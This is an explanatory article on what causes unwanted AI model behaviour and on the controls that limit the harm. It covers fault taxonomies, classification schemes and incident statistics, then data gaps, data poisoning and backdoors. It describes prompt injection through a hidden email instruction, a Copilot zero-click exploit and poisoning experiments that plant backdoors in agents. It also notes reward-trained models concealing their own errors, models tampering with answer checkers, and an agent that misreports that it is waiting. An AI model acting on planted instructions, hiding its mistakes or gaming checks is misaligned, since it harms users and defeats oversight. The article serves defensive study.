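# Causes of unwanted AI model behaviour and the controls that limit its harm

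## What unwanted behaviour is and how it leads to harm

Unwanted behaviour is any output or action of an AI model that departs from what the people responsible for the model intend. Examples include a chatbot inventing a court ruling and an email assistant sending a private letter to the wrong address. Sometimes an attacker causes the behaviour, but often the cause is poor training data, a change in the world after training, or an engineer's mistake. It helps to have one term for all of these because the harm to the person whose letter went astray is the same in each case, and because the cause may stay unknown for some time.

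The OWASP AI Exchange, a free public guide to AI security, uses the term in this broad sense. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes advice on software security written by volunteers. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". It took its present name a year later and became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025. According to its *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange has more than 300 pages by over 170 authors, and has contributed 70 pages each to a planned international standard on AI security (ISO/IEC 27090) and to the European security standard for the EU AI Act. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, names van der Veer as co-editor of the European standard.

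Most of the OWASP AI Exchange's guidance concerns attacks. The part of its *General controls* that covers unwanted behaviour in general also lists causes that involve no attacker, such as incorrect training data and engineering mistakes. It therefore treats the problem as a shared responsibility "beyond just security".

### How a model is built and used

Modern AI models learn from examples, unlike ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers feed very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and developers have a poor understanding of how a finished set of weights produces a given answer.

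An organisation deploys a model by putting it inside a product. It can rent a model that a supplier hosts, run a model obtained elsewhere, or train or adapt one itself. In each case it adds a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and often a store of documents, a memory of earlier sessions and connections to other services. The OWASP AI Exchange tells security staff in a primer that "The model is not the system". Even if a model passed every test, the product can still give it the wrong documents.

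When someone uses the product, the software combines the system prompt, the user's request and any fetched material into one input, and the model computes an output from it. This normally doesn't change the model's weights. Anything in the input can influence the output, including text that the engineers meant the model to treat only as data.

An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that builds the input, calls the tools and keeps track of the task. The model produces a request, such as a call to a search function. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the next input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The Exchange treats being agentic as a matter of degree, ranging from a camera that opens a door, which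 is mildly agentic, to systems that plan, act and run in loops without any human intervention. A person usually reads a chatbot's output before it has any effect, but an agent may already have changed something by the time a person checks. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people will find it harder to step in before a failure does damage.

Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email each morning and can send messages on the user's behalf. One day it forwards private mail to a stranger.

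### Who decides what is wanted

The forwarding is unwanted only if someone else's intentions count and the stranger's do not. For a general-purpose model, three parties usually have a say: the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it and the user. Their wishes can conflict, and the large developers publish rules for resolving those conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority and the higher level prevails. A user who asks for a good-natured roasting should generally get one, because that request outranks a default rule against abuse. But the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, so a user's disappointment doesn't prove that the model's behaviour was unwanted.

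Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. The model should respect the interests of third parties, but they are not principals. The stranger in the email case is a third party, so even if he asked for the mail in a message that the assistant read, his request gives the assistant no authority to send it.

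Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. A published target is still useful because, as OpenAI puts it, it "helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". But it cannot settle every case. OpenAI's document leaves out much of the product around the model, and the OWASP AI Exchange points out that in many applications nobody can fully specify wanted behaviour. Suppose the user tells the assistant to forward a message to a colleague, and the older thread quoted underneath contains a remark about that colleague's salary. The assistant has done exactly what it was told, but most users would still call the result unwanted.

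Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) judges a system by its function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than by its written specification. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. In that case the specification was at fault, and people may discover this only from the consequences. The paper concludes that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

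### Fault, error and failure

The same paper supplies a vocabulary for how things go wrong, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. It has three terms.

A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. For example, if a programmer gets the leap-year rule wrong in a billing program, the wrong rule is a fault. On 29 February the program calculates and stores a wrong date, which is an error. The failure occurs when a customer receives an invoice with that date.

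The fault in this example had no effect for years. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault *dormant* until it produces an error and *active* once it does, and they call the input that triggers it the activation pattern. Many errors never affect the program's output. The program may overwrite the false date before anyone needs it, or a second calculation may catch it. An undetected error is *latent*, and a system can contain one for a long time without showing any sign of it.

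The chain also repeats from one level to the next. When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault in the system that contains it. That system may then fail too, or it may tolerate the fault.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter as well. Somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes backwards. A malicious fault from outside is an attack, in the paper's terms, but an outside fault can do damage only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in. An investigator could blame the break-in on the burglar or on the unlocked window, and would be right both times. (The paper also sorts faults into a detailed set of classes.)

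### Cause, event and harm

For an AI model, the chain runs from cause to event to harm. The cause is the fault, attack or change that leads the model to behave in an unwanted way. The event is the moment when the model produces the unwanted output or attempts the unwanted action. The harm is the damage, large or small, that may follow.

At least three quite different causes could make the email assistant forward private mail to a stranger.

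An attacker may have poisoned the training set by planting texts among those the developer collected. These texts link a harmless-looking phrase, such as a particular invoice heading, to forwarding mail to a certain address. Training would have built that link into the model's weights, and the assistant would still have passed its tests because none of them contained the phrase.

A stranger may also plant an instruction in a message to the user, perhaps in white text on a white background, directing any assistant that reads it to forward the ten latest messages. The software places this instruction in the same input as the user's own request, and the model follows it.

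Or an administrator may have made a mistake when changing the system prompt. She wanted the assistant to copy all correspondence about contracts to the legal department, but she mistyped the department's address, so the assistant sends the copies to someone else. Nobody attacked the system, and the model is following its prompt.

In each case, the event is a request from the model to the email tool, with private text in the body and an outsider's address in the recipient field. In the older vocabulary, the corrupted weights, the planted line and the mistyped address are faults. The error is whatever they put wrong in the assistant's working state, such as a plan that now includes forwarding. The request is a failure of the model. Because the model is only one component of the assistant, that failure is also a fault for the software around it. That software may send the message or stop it,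 so the event and the harm need separate names.

All three causes can be present before they do any harm. The corrupted weights have no effect until the invoice heading appears, the planted line has none until the assistant reads it in the inbox, and the mistyped address has none until the first message about a contract. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a comparable and serious flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's internal data. Abdullahi (2025), in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, reported that an attacker could have extracted private data by sending a carefully written email, with no action by the recipient. Microsoft patched the flaw and stated that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

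An event can also pass without harm. The outsider's address may no longer exist, the email tool may refuse unknown recipients, or the forwarded messages may turn out to be newsletters. Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, just over half, without outside help. One agent, looking up a flight, typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and soon reopened the airline's site to continue. The share varied a good deal by setting, and in the group of pure web tasks it was only 66 of 201 errors.

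That figure is encouraging about slips but is weak evidence about attacks. An agent can notice that it typed into the wrong box, but a model that has mistaken a planted instruction for a legitimate one has no such signal, because it now treats forwarding the mail as part of its task. Some events also do their damage at once. Wang and colleagues distinguish a malformed tool call, from which an agent can recover, from an unauthorised disclosure, which is a safety failure whatever answer the agent finally gives. Forwarding the mail is therefore a safety failure even if the morning summary is accurate.

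Wang and colleagues also retell a case from a simulated software company that involved no attacker. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's original name. A long delay between a fault and its visible symptom seems to be typical. In 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs, so these numbers are rough.

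Avižienis and colleagues grade the severity of harm by comparing it with the benefit of the service when it works. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as that benefit, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude larger. A newsletter sent by mistake is minor by this standard. A leaked medical file or takeover offer could do more harm than years of summaries did good, even though the model made the same kind of request to the same tool in both cases.

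### Blast radius

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends largely on the model's access. A model's blast radius is everything it could damage with the access it has if it misbehaved. For the email assistant, that might mean every message in the mailbox, every person it can write to and every account whose password-reset links arrive there. Adding access to the company's shared drive would increase the blast radius, even though the model would be no more likely to go wrong. Allowing it to write only to people in the user's address book would reduce the blast radius, whichever of the three causes is at work. An earlier edition of the *AI Security Overview* says that an assistant that can send emails is powerful, but its owner would probably want it to ask before sending a thousand of them.

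The OWASP AI Exchange applies this idea in how it organises its guidance. It discusses defences against particular attacks, such as data poisoning and prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input), under those attacks. It groups "controls to limit the effects of unwanted behaviour" separately and notes that some people call this blast radius control. The group includes oversight of the model's outputs and actions, and what the Exchange calls least model privilege, which means minimising what a model can do or see in case someone manipulates it or it "makes a mistake by itself". It also includes measures such as training the model to behave well and testing it for bias, but the heading fits these less well because they are largely used before anything has gone wrong.

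The reason for a separate group is that the other defences may fail. The OWASP AI Exchange advises people who deploy a model to assume that an attack using planted instructions can still succeed, even after developers have trained the model to resist such instructions and added filters to catch them.

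## How the causes are classified

The OWASP AI Exchange sorted attacks so that it could match defences to particular ones. Other groups have also classified the causes of unwanted behaviour, and their schemes differ largely because they serve different purposes. A security engineer needs to know where an attacker gets in, whereas a safety researcher may care more about whether the model itself is working against its developers.

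### Dividing attacks by where they enter

The OWASP AI Exchange classifies attacks first by how the attacker reaches the system. Development-time attacks reach the data or the model before release, for example by poisoning the training set. Attacks through use arrive in the model's ordinary input, and include prompt injection and evasion. In evasion, an attacker crafts data to push the model into a wrong decision, for example by adding words to a spam email so that a filter lets it through. The remaining attacks are conventional attacks on the running system, such as breaking into a server and altering the deployed model.

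The second question is what the attacker wants, which may be to disclose confidential information, to deceive people by manipulating the model's behaviour, or to disrupt the service. Some attacks in the resulting matrix do not cause unwanted behaviour. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights harms the owner without changing how the model behaves.

The OWASP AI Exchange lists these causes that involve no attacker: insufficient or incorrect training data, drift (a model fits the world less well because the world has changed), mistakes in model and data engineering, and feedback loops, in which a model's output ends up in the training data of later models. The list is not organized by a single criterion, and its entries overlap, since a feedback loop can make training data incorrect.

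The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides attacks more finely and leaves everything else out. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its reference taxonomy, classify an attack by five things:

- the type of system, either predictive (such as a spam filter) or generative (such as a chatbot)
- the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker mounts it
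- the attacker's goals
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge, for example of how the model learned

The index of attacks on generative systems groups them mainly by the attacker's goal: breaking the system's availability, integrity or privacy, or misusing it. Supply chain attacks have a separate heading. Because a technique can serve more than one goal, it can appear several times. For example, indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in material that the model reads, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues accept that design flaws also cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, but they don't cover those failures.

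### Dividing faults by origin and intent

Avižienis and colleagues wanted a single scheme for accidents and attacks. They describe every fault from eight viewpoints, with two possible values for each:

- it arose during development or during operation
- it lies inside or outside the system
- its cause is natural or human
- it affects hardware or software
- its author was malicious or not
- its author acted deliberately or not
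- it came from accident or from incompetence
- it is permanent or transient

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which the paper rates only 31 as likely. Many of the others make no sense. For instance, a cosmic ray has no objective, so the questions about malice, deliberateness and competence do not apply to it.

A deliberate fault need not be malicious. A nondeliberate fault is a mistake that the person did not notice making. A deliberate fault is a decision that the person meant to make and that turned out to be bad, often a compromise for the sake of performance, convenience or cost. For example, if a developer lets the email assistant write to any address because confirming new recipients would annoy users, the fault is deliberate but not malicious. People often recognise such faults only after a failure. Telling accident from incompetence can be hard, and may take a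 board of inquiry or a court. Organisations can be incompetent too. In the paper's example, a project to replace the American air traffic control system failed completely at a cost of $1.5 billion.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a much smaller scheme for classifying how AI systems become dangerous. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) crosses two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, and independently. A tester or janitor who sabotages the software before release falls under "on purpose, before deployment". Radiation that flips a bit in the hardware of a running system is an environmental cause after deployment. "Independently" covers systems that modify themselves. Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the most dangerous cause, because somebody who sets out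 to build a harmful AI can include every other kind of flaw in it.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted this scheme in *The AI Risk Repository*, which describes an MIT database of risks collected from published frameworks. They ask whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each question also allows the answer "other" for mixed or unclear cases. The change is useful because Yampolskiy's four causes combine who acted with whether they meant to, while separate questions allow a risk to be classified as both intentional and caused by an AI.

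### Working back from the remedy or the unsafe action

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups causes by what a defender would do about them. The paper focuses mainly on harm on a scale that affects humanity, but its definitions apply to AI in general. In *misuse*, the user is the adversary and instructs the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A *mistake* is harm that the AI did not foresee, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any single one would not have prevented the harm.

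Shah and colleagues aim to group causes that call for similar defences. They state that the grouping "is not a categorization". The areas do not cover everything, and they overlap, as they would if a misaligned model recruited a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

A method from safety engineering begins at the other end, with the damage. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which issues commands to something below it and receives feedback in return. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. For the email assistant, the analysis would go roughly like this:

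1. The analyst names the loss to avoid, here private mail reaching an outsider, and the hazard that could lead to it, a state in which private text can go to an address the user has not approved.
2. The analyst draws the control structure. The user directs the assistant, which directs the mailbox, and the morning summary is the user's feedback.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. These are commands that would create a hazard if a controller gave them, failed to give them, gave them at the wrong time or kept them up for the wrong length of time. "Send this text to that address" is one.
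4. Only then does the analyst ask what could bring the command about, working through the controller's decision rule, its picture of the situation, the sensors and the delays.

The last step can reveal causes that a list of attacks would miss. For example, if the morning summary never mentions sent mail, the user has no reason to intervene, and the forwarding could go on for weeks. The step can also reveal losses that occur even though nothing is broken. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard.

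The analyst can also invert a hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that private text must not go to an unapproved address. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a more general example, that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Neither constraint includes a cause. The method has had limited use on AI so far. Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple control structure in operation, left out systems with several agents, and did not try to address alignment.

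### One failure under seven schemes

Three causes could explain why the email assistant forwarded private mail to a stranger: poisoned training text, an instruction planted in a message, or an address that an administrator mistyped in the system prompt after launch. None of the papers classifies this case, so the entries below apply their definitions to it.

| Scheme | Poisoned training text | Planted instruction | Mistyped address |
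|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Development-time attack | Attack through use | No attack; nearest entry is an engineering mistake |
| Avižienis and colleagues | Malicious development fault | Malicious operational fault from outside | Nonmalicious, nondeliberate configuration fault in operation |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, before deployment | On purpose, after deployment | By mistake, after deployment |
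| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, before deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human, unintentional, after deployment |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Backdoor poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Out of scope |
| Shah and colleagues | Arguably misalignment | Between misuse and mistake | Mistake |
| Barrett and colleagues (STPA) | Unsafe send command, from a corrupted decision rule | Same command, from a false picture of what the user wants | Same command, from a wrong instruction higher up |

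Under most of the schemes, the cause in the poisoned text case is a malicious person acting before release. The DeepMind grouping is the exception. By the time the assistant is running, the poisoner may be long gone, and the defender faces a model that has learned to do something harmful. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even an "instinctive" bias learned in training, so the case can be read as misalignment. Someone who doubts that a habit tied to an invoice heading amounts to knowledge would classify it as a mistake.

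The planted instruction also fits the same grouping badly, but for a different reason. The adversary is someone other than the user, and the model does not detect that it is doing harm.

NIST has no class for the mistyped address. The other schemes count it as a mistake but differ on who made it. In the DeepMind grouping it is the AI's mistake, while in the scheme by Avižienis and colleagues it is the administrator's. The class can also depend on timing. If the administrator had made the same slip a week before launch, the Yampolskiy and MIT schemes would move it to "before deployment", even though the prompt, the model and the leak would be identical.

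### What the counts show

The advantage of the MIT questions over the others is that people have applied them to large collections of risks. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, adding the latest in December 2025, and could code 1,480 of the risks by cause. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it, while the other 25% spanned both phases or had no stated time. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. These percentages reflect which risks people chose to include in risk frameworks, not how likely or severe those risks are.

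Recorded incidents are split far less evenly between pre-deployment and post-deployment. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, had 988 incidents coded with the same questions. Of these, 958 (97%) were classified as post-deployment, 22 (2%) as pre-deployment and 8 as "other". The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident overview*, an undated page, also gives a pre-deployment share of 2%. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*, and its *Incident timeline* shows that the share never exceeded a few percent in any year. The agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets of figures come from the same underlying reports and rely on automatic classification.

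The count of pre-deployment incidents, 22 in the whole collection or about one in fifty, probably understates how many began during development. The July listing had 253 incidents under "lack of capability or robustness" and another 115 under unfair discrimination, and many problems of both kinds start with the training data or the design. The classifier evidently went by when the harm occurred. The definition allows this, because deployment means use by end users and the category concerns the stage at which a risk is "presented as occurring".

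There are also practical reasons for recording incidents at the stage when the harm appears. A model that nobody uses yet can harm few people, so there is little to report. Once it is in use, people who report incidents have usually seen its output but have no access to its training data. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, a risk framework for India, argue that when harm shows up in a live product, its causes were probably already present in the design. They apply this even to a user who makes a malicious deepfake, tracing the harm to the model's missing safeguards. Under the MIT questions, the cause would instead be a human acting intentionally after deployment.

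Finding the earlier cause takes an investigation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts AI incident databases, which are community efforts, with those in aviation, where specialist teams investigate each accident at length before the details enter the public record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of incidents, but describes some of the emerging reporting processes as underdeveloped. The AI Incident Database has a second taxonomy for technical causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures, though it cannot supply facts missing from the original report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes how this taxonomy relates what a system was for and how it worked to the technical factors behind its failure.

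The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels about half of its incidents "intentional", and this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. When a fraudster clones a voice, the software may have worked as its makers intended, so the number of AI incidents does not measure how often models behave in unwanted ways. Reporting is also voluntary, so a scandal involving a well-known politician is more likely to enter the database than an unnoticed email leak.

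### Attacks that span stages

Attacks that involve two stages are hard to classify under any scheme that assigns each cause to one stage. The OWASP AI Exchange gives two examples. In the first, an attacker breaks into a training database, plants poisoned samples, waits until the developer has trained the model, and then sends the inputs that trigger the corrupted behaviour. In the second, an attacker steals a model from the development environment, experiments on the copy until a manipulated input works, and then uses that input against the deployed system. The Exchange treats each attack as a combination of several threats.

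Yampolskiy conceded that dangerous properties can enter at both stages and that most of his examples would fit more than one category. The MIT scheme puts such cases in "other", together with risks whose timing nobody stated. Slattery and colleagues add that the boundary between the stages is blurred because developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. This problem arises even without an attacker. In a feedback loop, the model's output during use becomes training data, so each stage affects the other.

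The older fault classes work better here, because Avižienis and colleagues classify each fault in a sequence separately. When an intruder exploits a programming flaw, the flaw is a non-malicious internal development fault, and running the exploit is a malicious external fault in operation. The poisoned assistant can be analysed in the same way. Planting the text is a malicious development fault. If the attacker later emails an invoice with the trigger heading, that is a second malicious fault. If an innocent supplier happens to use the heading, the planted text is the only fault, and it lies dormant until the supplier's message activates it. To classify faults this way, the analyst has to know the whole sequence, which someone reading a brief incident report seldom does.

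### Misalignment and the question of intent

Suppose nobody attacked the assistant. During training, the developer rewarded it when users approved of its summaries, and it learned that summaries mentioning its errors got less approval. It now forwards a message to the wrong person and leaves the mistake out of its summary.

Avižienis and colleagues would have to call this a nonmalicious development fault, and a deliberate one if the developer knew the reward was a compromise. Yampolskiy lists goals misaligned with human values among mistakes made before deployment. But under the MIT questions, a coder could reasonably choose AI, intentional and after deployment, which is nearly the opposite on every count. The NIST index has an entry for misaligned outputs, but treats them as something an attacker causes. The OWASP AI Exchange list has no close match, although "mistakes during model and data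 engineering" could be stretched to cover it.

Both kinds of answer are partly correct, because a person made a poor choice early on and the model concealed something later. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically, because a mistake involves no adversary. But testing is less reassuring if the model may hide what it does, so the concealment matters a great deal to a defender. In 2015, Yampolskiy had already raised the extreme case of an AI that passes every relevant test for years while pretending to be harmless.

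Describing a model as hiding or pretending raises the question of whether it can intend anything. The classifications mostly avoid this question through the way they define their terms. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but they don't specify who must expect it. Shah and colleagues say they use a "very expansive notion of what it means to know something". It includes a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good, and a model that does harm without trying to conceal it. Avižienis and colleagues count malicious software among the possible intruders, but they class malicious faults as human-made. The malice therefore belongs to whoever wrote the software, whereas nobody wrote the misaligned assistant to do harm.

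These definitions make the labels workable, but they don't show that a model has intentions in the sense that a person does. The 699 incidents that the AI Incident Database attributes to AI aren't evidence of that either. A defender can instead ask whether anything will look for another route to the harmful outcome if a control blocks the first. Nothing will if the cause is a mistyped address, but an attacker who plants instructions probably will, and a misaligned model might. An engineer can investigate this by blocking a route in a test and watching what the model does next, without settling whether the model has intentions.

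### What a classification is good for

If the email tool blocks private text from being sent to unknown addresses, it stops all three leaks even if nobody knows the cause. The OWASP AI Exchange takes the same approach to risk analysis. It treats unwanted model behaviour as a threat in every application and always requires controls on its effects. Questions about causes come afterwards and help to select preventive controls and decide who is responsible for them. If a supplier trained the model, the organisation has to choose that supplier carefully and check that the model is authentic. If the organisation trained the model, it has to protect its own data and engineering environment. If the model reads documents from outside, somebody has to deal with indirect prompt injection.

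Knowing the possible causes also helps an organisation judge how likely an event is. A spammer gains from fooling a spam filter, but a patient who photographs a skin condition normally has no reason to want a wrong diagnosis. One hypothetical exception in the Exchange is a patient who fakes the condition to claim compensation from a restaurant. Motive doesn't help in estimating the likelihood of accidental causes, so the organisation would look at how often its staff change the system prompt and whether a second person checks the changes.

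Classification also helps with design. Avižienis and colleagues suggest that a customer who knows the possible fault classes can decide which ones a system's specification should cover. Slattery and colleagues recommend their taxonomies for risk assessment and audits, though they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently. Inconsistency would matter more for statistics than for a checklist, where an entry still prompts someone to consider the risk even if its category is debatable.

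The cause of an event determines how to fix it. If an address was mistyped, the administrator can correct it in a minute. If an instruction was planted in a message, somebody has to find the message and remove it from wherever the assistant might read it again, including its memory. If the model was trained on poisoned text, deleting the invoice that triggered the leak achieves little, because the next invoice with the same heading will trigger another. The organisation would need to retrain or replace the model, or keep it away from private mail until it can do so.

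## Causes that arise in development

Poisoned text is one of several causes of unwanted behaviour that can affect a model's weights. Others arise while a developer collects data, decides what to reward, writes the training code or takes a model from a supplier. The finished model may still appear to work normally.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the public web. During *fine-tuning*, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. During *reinforcement learning*, it makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests, or a second model that predicts what people would approve of. Before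 release, the developer tests the model, mostly with the kinds of request it expects from users.

### Missing and wrong examples

A model can learn a pattern that works only on its training examples. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. That shortcut works on the training data if one hospital in the collection treats far more pneumonia patients than the others. Such data contain too few healthy patients from that hospital and too few sick ones from elsewhere.

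Testing reveals a gap in the training data only if the test set includes the missing cases. Teams often take the test set from the same collection as the training data, so it has the same gap. An X-ray classifier tested this way could score well and then fail at a hospital whose X-rays were not in the collection.

Wrong examples can be false statements on web pages. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that an attacker may plant such statements, but that they also get into training data by accident. It places the accidental cases outside the scope of security. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding errors that affect common questions.

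Rare errors in training data are harder to find, and a few can be enough to teach a model a bad habit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a task in which a model could either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checked the answer. They then fine-tuned models on worked examples from another model, a common way to pass on a skill. The models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the examples showed it. Reinforcement learning later amplified the habit and spread it to other kinds of problem. At that 1% rate, a reviewer who read 50 examples at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing no tampering.

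### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts a model's training data. OWASP distinguishes sabotage, which spoils a model's answers to regular inputs, from targeted poisoning, which creates a *backdoor* that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. In its example, an attacker adds pictures of houses to a training set and labels them as fighter planes, so that an autonomous missile attacks houses. A good test set may well catch that. But the attacker could poison only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors, then later paint crosses on the houses to be attacked. A test set probably won't catch this, because no tester would think of including such a picture.

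Planting text or images in a dataset gathered from the web is cheap. Some image datasets contain only the web addresses of images, and whoever controls an address can change what it shows after the dataset's makers have listed it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60.

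Attackers need roughly the same number of poisoned documents for large models as for small ones, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Researchers had assumed that attackers needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include the weights), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever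 it saw the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (short pieces of text, roughly words), or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that switched off refusals. This counts against one defence on OWASP's list, outnumbering the poisoned samples with clean ones.

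The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment made the model produce gibberish, a fairly harmless payload chosen because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

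*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up a year later, filled much of that gap. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text and used clean data for the rest of training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The finished models were agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made them download and run an attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the success rate was 13% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for the one with 1.7 billion and 93% for the one with 4 billion.

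Those figures are for a certain kind of file path, a trigger that can occur naturally in the victim's own work. An artificial trigger, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, reached only 10.5% in the largest model. A poison rate of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, far more than 250 documents. But the largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

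Some poisoning is less persistent than a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting comments in public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept under 15%. A plausible reason that backdoors last longer is that clean fine-tuning gives a model practice in answering ordinary questions, which can overwrite a general preference, but never shows it the backdoor's trigger.

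Backdoors usually pass tests because the tests don't contain the trigger. When Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents a standard set of clean requests, the malicious command never appeared. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Testers also can't find a backdoor by reading the model's weights, the way a programmer might spot a suspicious line of code.

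### Model output as training data

Language models now produce much of the new text on the web, and developers also use them to generate training data. If each model learns mainly from the previous model's output, quality can decline from one generation to the next, an effect known as *model collapse*.

The main mechanism is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original text concerns a rare disease, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. A sample of 1,000 sentences from the model has a 37% chance of containing none about the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A successor that learns only from such a sample cannot recover the topic. Rare material therefore disappears first, and each model's errors add to those of its predecessors.

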